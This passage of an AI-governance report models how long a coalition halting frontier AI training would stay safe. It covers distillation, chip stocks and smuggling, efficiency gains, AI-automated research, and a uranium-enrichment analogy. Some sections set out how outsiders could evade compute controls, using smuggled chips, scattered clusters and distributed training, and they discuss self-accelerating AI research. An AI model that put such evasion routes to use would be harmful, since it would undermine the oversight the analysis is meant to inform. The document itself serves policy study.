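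Knowing that something is possible also helps developers catch up. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much. The newsletter Interconnects contrasts R1, which came from a quick switch to reasoning, with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the leaders in 2026 by improving and scaling up familiar methods with far fewer resources.

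Distillation probably gives followers their largest advantage over the leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT's thirtyfold saving applied to a limited set of language tasks. For the broad abilities of a current model, Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving and doubts that it reaches tenfold.

Smaller student models perform worse. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on R1's outputs. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a mathematics contest, close to R1's 80 percent, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent. Student models also tend to do better on popular tests than on other work. A developer that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task probably still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes more compute and many practice problems.

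Distillation does not need much data. About four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked case

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Under US export controls it had trained the model on H800s, a weaker version of the H100, for about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours. Dividing each model's training compute by its chip-seconds, from the exact hours that Josephson gives, shows how much work each chip did:

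DeepSeek-V3: 3.4 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

DeepSeek's chips worked at the same rate as Meta's, so the whole saving came from needing fewer operations. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token, and both companies used around 15 trillion tokens, but V3 has fewer active parameters. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture of experts, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion, an eleventh as many.

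V3 scored 132 on Epoch AI's index and Llama scored 128, although a model that uses so few parameters per token would normally be worse. The comparison can't separate the effect of V3's mixture-of-experts design from that of better data. Gundlach's team credits mixture of experts with at most a twofold gain, so by its estimate most of the difference would come from something else.

V3 was a few months behind the closed models of the time. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, its score falls between those of the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight times as much training compute as V3. But in the same month as V3, OpenAI released the full version of o1, which scored higher, at 141.

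The 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the final run for V3. AI companies use most of their research compute on experiments, so a developer starting from nothing would have needed many more chip-hours to build V3. A non-participant that used DeepSeek's published methods could skip some of those experiments.

### What the gaps imply for an agreement

All these lags come from a period when the leaders sold access to their models, researchers published and changed jobs freely, and the followers had large clusters. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute that MIRI's treaty would allow, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took almost ten times that limit. If China joined the coalition, its developers would have to stop too, and the relevant lag would be the next country's.

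There is much less evidence about countries other than the United States and China. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about as well as o1-preview, which was released eight months earlier. The best Chinese open-weight models at the time were closer to the leaders, even though export controls restricted Chinese developers but not Mistral. States with fewer chips and researchers than France would presumably be further behind.

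A coalition could lengthen the lag by cutting non-participants off from its models. Suppose distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of three. A developer with no stronger model to learn from reduces its compute needs threefold each year, so without distillation the follower would need another year to make up the difference. If it also lost access to published methods and experienced staff, it would improve more slowly too. The leading companies could do part of this without a treaty by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

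But developers can't take back what they have already published. If the coalition had halted at the start of December 2026, every non-participant with enough hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would have started three months behind the best public model, or perhaps five or six months behind if private tests are right. It could have kept training smaller models on Kimi's outputs indefinitely. With the leaders halted, it would have had only those few months of progress to make up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up with a halted leader, which suggests that a state with a large enough cluster could catch up, though slowly.

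The cut-off would have much more effect on progress beyond the coalition's frozen level, where there would be no published model to copy. It would also work better if it came early. If members stopped publishing weights a year before they halted, non-participants would start from models about a year older, unless developers outside the coalition had published better ones.

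## How much computing power lies outside a coalition, and how long old chips stay useful

A state outside the agreement can run a downloaded model on a few chips, but going beyond that model requires training, which takes many more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Installation takes weeks or months, so the chips running at that point probably had the computing power of 12 to 16 million H100s.

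The unit of computing power here is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3. An A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, counts as about 0.32. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

The world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports a similar average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth will probably slow a little, because the total's growth rate eventually falls to that of chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

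### Where the chips are and who owns them

Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they go. From these records, it estimates that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead compiled public information on more than 500 systems and found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China.

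Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

If the United States and China formed a coalition, 18 percent of the world's AI computing power would be located outside it, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents as of the end of 2025. Much of that would not be fully independent of the coalition, because American companies own many data centres abroad and some of the other host states would probably join. But Epoch AI's ownership data don't record where each chip is, so they can't show how much of the 3.6 million belongs to companies that a member state could regulate.

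Inspectors who watched only the leading AI developers would miss most of the chips. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models and to systems that choose which ads and posts people see. Their owners could switch many of those chips to training language models.

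All these counts are rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). The error was about as large as the total computing power that Chinese companies legally owned. Published estimates of the capacity of Chinese data centres of all kinds differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

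### How large the largest sites have become

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI servers, estimated their electrical power from the size and number of the cooling units, and worked out which Huawei chips would have filled them, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

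SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. This is about as much as all Chinese companies together legally owned at the end of 2025.

At 40 percent utilization, and if Huawei's chips and software worked as well as Nvidia's, Horinger could still perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. That is twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and eighty times MIRI's proposed ceiling.

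### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

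Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate trade. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false, then raised it because investigators miss many cases. It guessed that they detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

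Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But his estimate built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of dealers, so the three estimates are not independent. Trade records are a better check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

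The totals can also change quickly. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

These estimates cover only chips that reached China, not those that other states have obtained without a record. If China joined a coalition, its government would also have to find several hundred thousand smuggled chips whose owners have reasons not to declare them.

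### A falling share can hide a growing stock

Coalition members might take comfort from the rising American share of the world's chips. The amount outside the coalition depends on two numbers, however:

computing power outside = share outside × world total

If the world's computing power triples in a year, the share outside a coalition has to fall by more than two thirds that year for the amount outside to shrink. Actual changes have been much smaller. By Epoch AI's count, the share belonging to everyone except the five large American companies fell by about a fifth, from 37 percent in early 2024 to 29 percent at the end of 2025. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would have multiplied the world total by about eight over those 21 months. Despite their smaller share, everyone else's computing power then grew about sixfold, from roughly 0.9 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

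Horinger's capacity grew slightly more than fourfold in 14 months, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or fourfold in 14 months. Horinger therefore gained almost no ground on the largest site, but the largest training run it could complete in a month grew about fourfold.

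Whether a particular training run is possible outside the coalition depends only on the absolute amount of computing power there, because the coalition's own chips cannot be used for the run. The outside share of the world's computing power is useful mainly for judging a military rivalry.

Barnett likewise argues that inspectors tracking chips might account for a large majority of the world's supply and still miss enough for one large, secret training run. He adds that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and that chips may be impossible to collect once they have spread widely.

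### How long chips last, and what happens to old ones

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million is the total number of chips sold, including those that have since broken or been scrapped. This barely inflates the figure at present because most of the chips are new. If the stock triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old and only a ninth is more than two years old.

There is little direct evidence on how long AI chips last, but prices suggest that chips from 2022 to 2024 are still valuable. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that opened in 2024 and has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. Together with part of Colossus 2, it will cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which gives owners a reason to keep older chips running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes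 that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years.

Chinese buyers were evidently still willing to pay smugglers for A100s in 2024, four years after the chip went on sale. CNAS assumed that A100s made up about a third of the chips smuggled into China that year, and Epoch AI thinks they made up about a sixth.

Much less is known about where A100s and H100s go when their first owners replace them. The largest smuggling cases involved new servers, not second-hand ones, and the ownership data assign chips to large buyers but don't cover resales. A coalition would have to start tracking resales to learn how many retired chips had reached non-participants.

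The number of old chips will soon be very large, whatever their exact lifetime. By the end of 2028, all the chips that make up the 20 million H100-equivalents will be at least three years old. Even if a tenth of them failed each year and nobody repaired any, about 15 million H100-equivalents would still work.

Companies often retire working chips because newer ones would earn more from the same building and electricity. A non-participant that can't buy newer chips has no such reason to retire its old ones, and the electricity to run them is affordable. Ten thousand A100s draw about 4 megawatts, or about 8 with cooling and other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them for six months would cost about $3.5 million.

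### What older chips could train in six months

The table gives the total training compute a cluster of A100s or H100s could deliver by running continuously for six months at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed.

| Number of chips | A100s (FLOP) | H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

A hundred A100s or H100s stay below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand A100s could do twice that much computation, and a thousand H100s could do nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. Ten thousand A100s could do about half the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

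Reaching the ceiling in six months would take about 500 A100s or 160 H100s. Black-market dealers in China have handled orders of this size. One told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price for an H100 was about $25,000, and black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times that. On the black market, 160 H100s would therefore cost between $6 million and $8 million.

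The table assumes good engineering. Slow connections between chips, frequent breakdowns or inexperienced staff would keep the owner from reaching 40 percent, but even at 20 percent the owner would need only twice as many chips. The figures cover one successful run and exclude the experiments and failed attempts that normally come before it.

### Could 16 H100s reach the ceiling in two years?

MIRI's proposed treaty would leave the smallest clusters unmonitored, with the limit at 16 H100s. In defence of this, MIRI says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, an unprecedentedly long run that inspectors might detect. Dividing the total by the number of chips and seconds gives the speed this assumes:

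10^24 ÷ (16 × 730 × 86,400) ≈ 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

This is the H100's full rated speed in the 16-bit format that most developers use, and no training run achieves that speed in 16-bit. It is also half of the H100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. A skilled developer training in 8-bit might conceivably reach half the rated speed, since utilization usually ranges from 20 to 60 percent.

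The run would take five years at 40 percent of the 16-bit speed, and almost six at the 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second that Meta and DeepSeek achieved on each chip. The figure of 730 days is therefore close to the fastest that such a cluster could manage, which is a sensible assumption when designing a limit. At 40 percent utilization, the same cluster would take about 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the level above which MIRI wants to monitor training.

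A single cluster of 16 H100s is a poor way to break the rule. Ten such clusters have the 160 H100s needed to break it in six months, if the owner can make them work together.

### Cheaper chips and training across distant sites

Small budgets go further as chips become more cost-effective. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has improved by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as many operations after 2.6 years and 3.7 times as many after five. The compute needed for a given capability falls faster, by a factor of three a year even at the lower of this report's two central rates. The two gains multiply for anyone able to buy new chips.

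The world's stock of chips has grown much faster than 30 percent a year because companies are spending more. The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. A non-participant with a fixed budget gets at most the 30 percent yearly gain in computing power per dollar. The rise in rental prices in 2026 cancelled about a year of that gain for anyone renting chips. Paying a smuggler one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price sets a buyer back by about one and a half to just over two and a half years of hardware progress. Export controls that force buyers onto the black market therefore raise their costs modestly, and also limit how many chips they can find.

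Distributed training could also make small stocks of chips more useful. Developers normally train a large model in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow. In distributed training, clusters at separate sites each do part of the work and combine their results over a network. Researchers have been looking for ways to make the sites communicate less, so that ordinary connections suffice. This wastes some computing power, but even if half the total were lost, three sites of equal size would accomplish more together than any one of them could alone.

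Scher and Thiergart warn that several stocks of, for example, 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run. Developers have little reason to do this while they can build large data centres openly, but a state hiding a forbidden run would have one. This is one reason they favour tracking chips as well as searching for large buildings. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for the unusual data traffic between sites, though he expects a capable state might disguise it.

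If distributed training works well enough, what non-participants can train is limited by the total number of chips they can persuade owners to contribute, rather than by the size of the largest cluster outside the coalition. That limit is much higher. There are 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, and even a hundredth of them running for a month at 40 percent utilization would perform almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

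## How long a small coalition would stay adequate: a worked calculation

A coalition is large enough as long as nobody outside it can train a dangerous model. How long that lasts depends on how much less compute outsiders have than such a model needs, and on how fast that gap shrinks.

Let N be the compute a dangerous model needs today, and C the compute a non-participant can put into one training run. Each year better methods divide N by a factor a, and more or better chips multiply C by a factor h. After t years the model needs N ÷ a^t and the non-participant has C × h^t. The two are equal when (a × h)^t = N ÷ C, which gives

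years = ln(N ÷ C) ÷ ln(a × h)

Nobody knows N for any dangerous capability, and the other inputs are rough, so every result below is illustrative.

### A hidden cluster and a legal run

Suppose a capability first needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A non-participant has 2,000 H100s and runs them for six months at 40 percent of their rated speed:

2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

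That is about a fortieth of what it needs. Suppose also that its compute grows 1.3-fold a year, which is roughly what a steady budget gains from better chips. If no model has the capability yet, the central estimate for the efficiency gain is threefold a year, and

ln(40) ÷ ln(3 × 1.3) ≈ 3.69 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 2.7 years.

If some developer has already built a model with the capability, the central estimate is tenfold, and the time a small coalition would stay adequate falls to 1.4 years. So a coalition that halts just after its members reach the capability would stay adequate for about half as long as one that halts just before.

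These are the dates when the run could start, and the model would be ready six months later. Starting earlier and training for longer would gain the non-participant very little, because it would have to use older methods and chips. The run that finishes first lasts 1 ÷ ln(a × h) years, which is about nine months at the threefold rate and five months at the tenfold rate.

A developer could also train the model legally. If a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, C would stay fixed at 10^24. The model needs 500 times that much compute. Better methods would bring that down to the cap in 5.7 years at the threefold rate and 2.7 years at the tenfold rate. The hidden cluster could train the model sooner, but far more developers could manage the legal run, since 160 H100s can do it in six months and developers in member states could do it as openly as those outside.

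The table gives illustrative times in years for a wider range of efficiency gains.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 2,000 H100s, compute growing 1.3-fold a year | 2,000 H100s, no growth | Run at a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7.0 | 14 | 24 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

### Which input matters most

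The next table starts from the 2.7-year case and changes one input at a time. The figures are again illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the capability needs | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^27 | 1.0 or 4.4 |
| Number of H100s | 2,000 | 20,000 or 200 | 1.0 or 4.4 |
| Yearly efficiency gain | 3-fold | 50-fold or 2-fold | 0.9 or 3.9 |
| Yearly growth in the non-participant's compute | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold (the world average) or none | 1.6 or 3.3 |
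| Share of rated speed achieved | 40 percent | 60 or 20 percent | 2.4 or 3.2 |

The first three sources of error are about equally important. The answer depends only on the logarithms of the compute needed and the number of chips, so an error of a factor of ten in either changes the answer by 1.7 years here, and by 0.9 years at the tenfold rate. But the estimate of the compute needed could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the answer could be anything from "already possible" to six years.

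A coalition can't choose how much compute a dangerous model needs, though. Of the inputs it might influence, the efficiency gain has the largest effect on how long the coalition stays adequate. Freezing the non-participant's chip stock extends that time only from 2.7 years to 3.3, while holding the efficiency gain to 1.3-fold extends it to 7.0. Doing both extends it to 14 years, because either kind of growth alone would eventually close the gap.

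Removing chips is a poor substitute for slowing efficiency gains. If training efficiency still improved threefold a year, the coalition would stay adequate for 14 years only if it left the non-participant with no more compute than one H100 provides in three days.

### What would lengthen or shorten the time

The formula assumes that a non-participant benefits from new methods as much as the leaders do. The non-participant may benefit less, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. The training experiments imply an efficiency gain of only about 1.58-fold a year for small runs, which would lengthen the 2.7 years to 5.1. That is probably an overestimate, since a run of 10^25 FLOP is large enough to get most of the benefit. Anson Ho also points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which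 methods that depend on scale would not easily explain.

Missing skills could matter more. The example assumes that all the compute goes into one successful run. If three quarters went on experiments and failed attempts, the non-participant would need another year at the threefold rate, or half a year at the tenfold rate. Using methods a year out of date would delay it by a further 10 or 11 months. A developer without a large cluster may also struggle to tell which methods to use. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones.

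Copying, by contrast, would shorten the time a small coalition stays adequate. If the non-participant steals a dangerous model, or someone publishes one, the non-participant needs no training compute. The tenfold rate already includes distillation, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

But the threefold rate mostly describes pre-training. Ho lists an estimate that a single improvement in later training is usually worth five to thirty times as much compute. A non-participant that found one worth ten times as much compute, and could apply it to this capability, would wait 1.0 year instead of 2.7. Barnett says that letting a model compute for longer before it answers might also make it dangerous without extra training, though this could take a large cluster.

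### AI systems that do AI research

The published efficiency rates mostly describe years when people did nearly all the research, but AI is quickly taking on a larger share. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

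One test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to measuring training efficiency. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Like FlashAttention, faster code reduces the chip time that training takes without reducing the number of operations.

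None of this measures how much faster AI as a whole is improving. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the supply of compute and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once.

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

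Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

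If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, each year would bring two years of progress. The threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the tenfold gain would become a hundredfold. The illustrative times would fall from 2.7 years to 1.5, and from 1.4 years to nine months. Across METR's full range, the 1.5-year figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 years.

That condition is doubtful for a non-participant. METR studied a company with enormous amounts of compute, and Anthropic redacted the evidence because it might speed up other developers. If the coalition had halted, its members might not be doing this research. The non-participant would then have to run its own AI researchers on chips that it also needs for training.

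It could still do some of this, since running such a model takes few chips. The treaty Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. A model that could automate AI research would count as dangerous in this sense. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

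### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

The formula also assumes a constant rate. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could instead keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In his model, this requires AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks, because the remaining human tasks would otherwise limit the pace of progress. AI systems also have to do more research with each unit of compute, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread more and more thinly over the tasks they take over.

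Each kind has to improve faster than research gets harder. For efficiency, the test is

efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency ÷ yearly growth in research effort,

with both growth rates in logarithms. Acceleration can continue only if the result is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Doubling all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when the next doubling requires 2. The corresponding figure for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above the line.

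Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges rest partly on judgement. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

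Efficiency here refers mainly to running AI researchers, not to training models. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments use, which could be the main limit. Ho thinks it probably will be, since much past progress seems to have come from scaling up a few methods. Even so, he gives about a 15 percent chance that, once AI research is automated, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the hidden cluster could start in under four months and the legal run in six or seven.

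Even much milder acceleration would hurt a coalition that was counting on a long window. Suppose the pace of efficiency gains doubled every year, so that a year's progress at the initial pace would take only six months a year later. If efficiency gains started at threefold a year, the 2.7 years would shrink to 1.6. If they started at 1.3-fold a year, with no growth in chips, the 14 years would shrink to 3.4. A coalition that slowed human researchers but left automated ones running could lose most of the time it expected to gain.

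### Points of no return that nobody can see

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett sorts the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to undo. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, the spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse, and continued efficiency gains are almost impossible to reverse. Efficiency gains are the hardest to undo because inspectors can't make researchers forget a method, though they can try to collect chips.

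Delay therefore sharply reduces how long the coalition would stay adequate. Suppose it could eventually freeze the non-participant's chips and hold the efficiency gain to 1.3-fold a year. If it did so immediately, it would stay adequate for 14 years in this example. If it waited a year while efficiency rose threefold and chips kept growing, it would have 8.8 years left, and after two such years it would have 3.7. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead, waiting one year would leave 4.2 years.

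If nobody slowed the efficiency gain, a single H100 running for six months could train the same model after about ten years at the threefold rate, or five at the tenfold rate.

Barnett also argues that governments can't tell when they are about to lose control. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself. N, C and a in the formula are therefore all partly hidden. Governments would notice nothing unusual when the gap closed, and might find out only after someone had finished training a model.

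A coalition that doesn't know the inputs shouldn't rely on the central estimate, which is 1.4 years in the tenfold case. Suppose the efficiency gain has an 80 percent chance of being between 2-fold and 50-fold, and the compute needed has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of 5 × 10^26. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the gap has about a 30 percent chance of closing within a year and a 10 percent chance of closing within six months. A coalition willing to accept a 10 percent risk would therefore have to act within six months. These odds are illustrative, like the rest of the calculation, but any wide spread in the inputs has a similar effect.

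The time could also turn out to be much longer than 1.4 years, and an argument based only on not knowing the time would justify acting early at almost any date. That argument is most convincing for measures that impose little burden. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production in few places and making developers report what their models can do, none of which stops anyone from training a model. A full halt would be a far greater burden, so governments would reasonably want better evidence about N before agreeing to one.

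Even extensive access to a company's data may not show precisely how much the company has sped up. METR said it had "unprecedented access" to one company's data, as quoted by Mowshowitz, but its estimate of that company's speedup still ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9.

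## A historical case: uranium enrichment became easier, but few states built weapons

Governments trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons also relied on a technical barrier, the difficulty of enriching uranium, but enrichment became easier. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the hardest step in building a bomb is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Enriching uranium for a bomb once took one of the largest factories in the world. Today most countries could probably do it in a building the size of a school cafeteria, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons.

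### How enrichment became easier

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms that behave nearly identically in chemical reactions but differ slightly in weight. The lighter one, uranium-235, powers reactors and bombs but makes up only about 0.7 percent of the total. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 percent needed for reactor fuel or the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb, according to FAS's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. Plants first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Each pass through a machine separates the isotopes only a little, so engineers connect many machines in a chain called a cascade.

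The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, the plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, enclosed 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

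A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Kemp tells its history in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski. Soviet researchers perfected the basic design in 1953 with help from captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt the machine in the United States, and the US Atomic Energy Commission published his reports. American officials then persuaded the other Western programmes to keep their research secret, but the basic design was already public. Within a decade, nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

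The Atomic Energy Commission understood the proliferation risk of gas centrifuges early. In 1960 its contractor Union Carbide wrote a secret study, which the research group National Security Archive later published in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion, and concluded that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult".

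### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Half a century later, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concluded that nearly all countries could build such a plant without foreign help or any materials that export controls could withhold. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the machine's technical requirements, and previously secret studies by the US and British governments. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

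Fourteen of the twenty countries developed centrifuges good enough for making weapons without foreign assistance. Kemp's chapter gives figures for the people, time and money involved:

| Task | People | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a centrifuge, US and British programmes from 1960 | no more than 15 technical staff each | about 15 months |
| Developing a centrifuge and a working cascade, Australian programme | 3 at first, never more than 6 | almost 6 years |
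| Developing a centrifuge, average of programmes with known dates | varies | 25 months, give or take 11 |
| Making 5,000 simple centrifuges | 15 to 30 workers | 1 year, at 20 a day |
| Buying 5,000 simple centrifuges | none | under $10 million in 2012 dollars |

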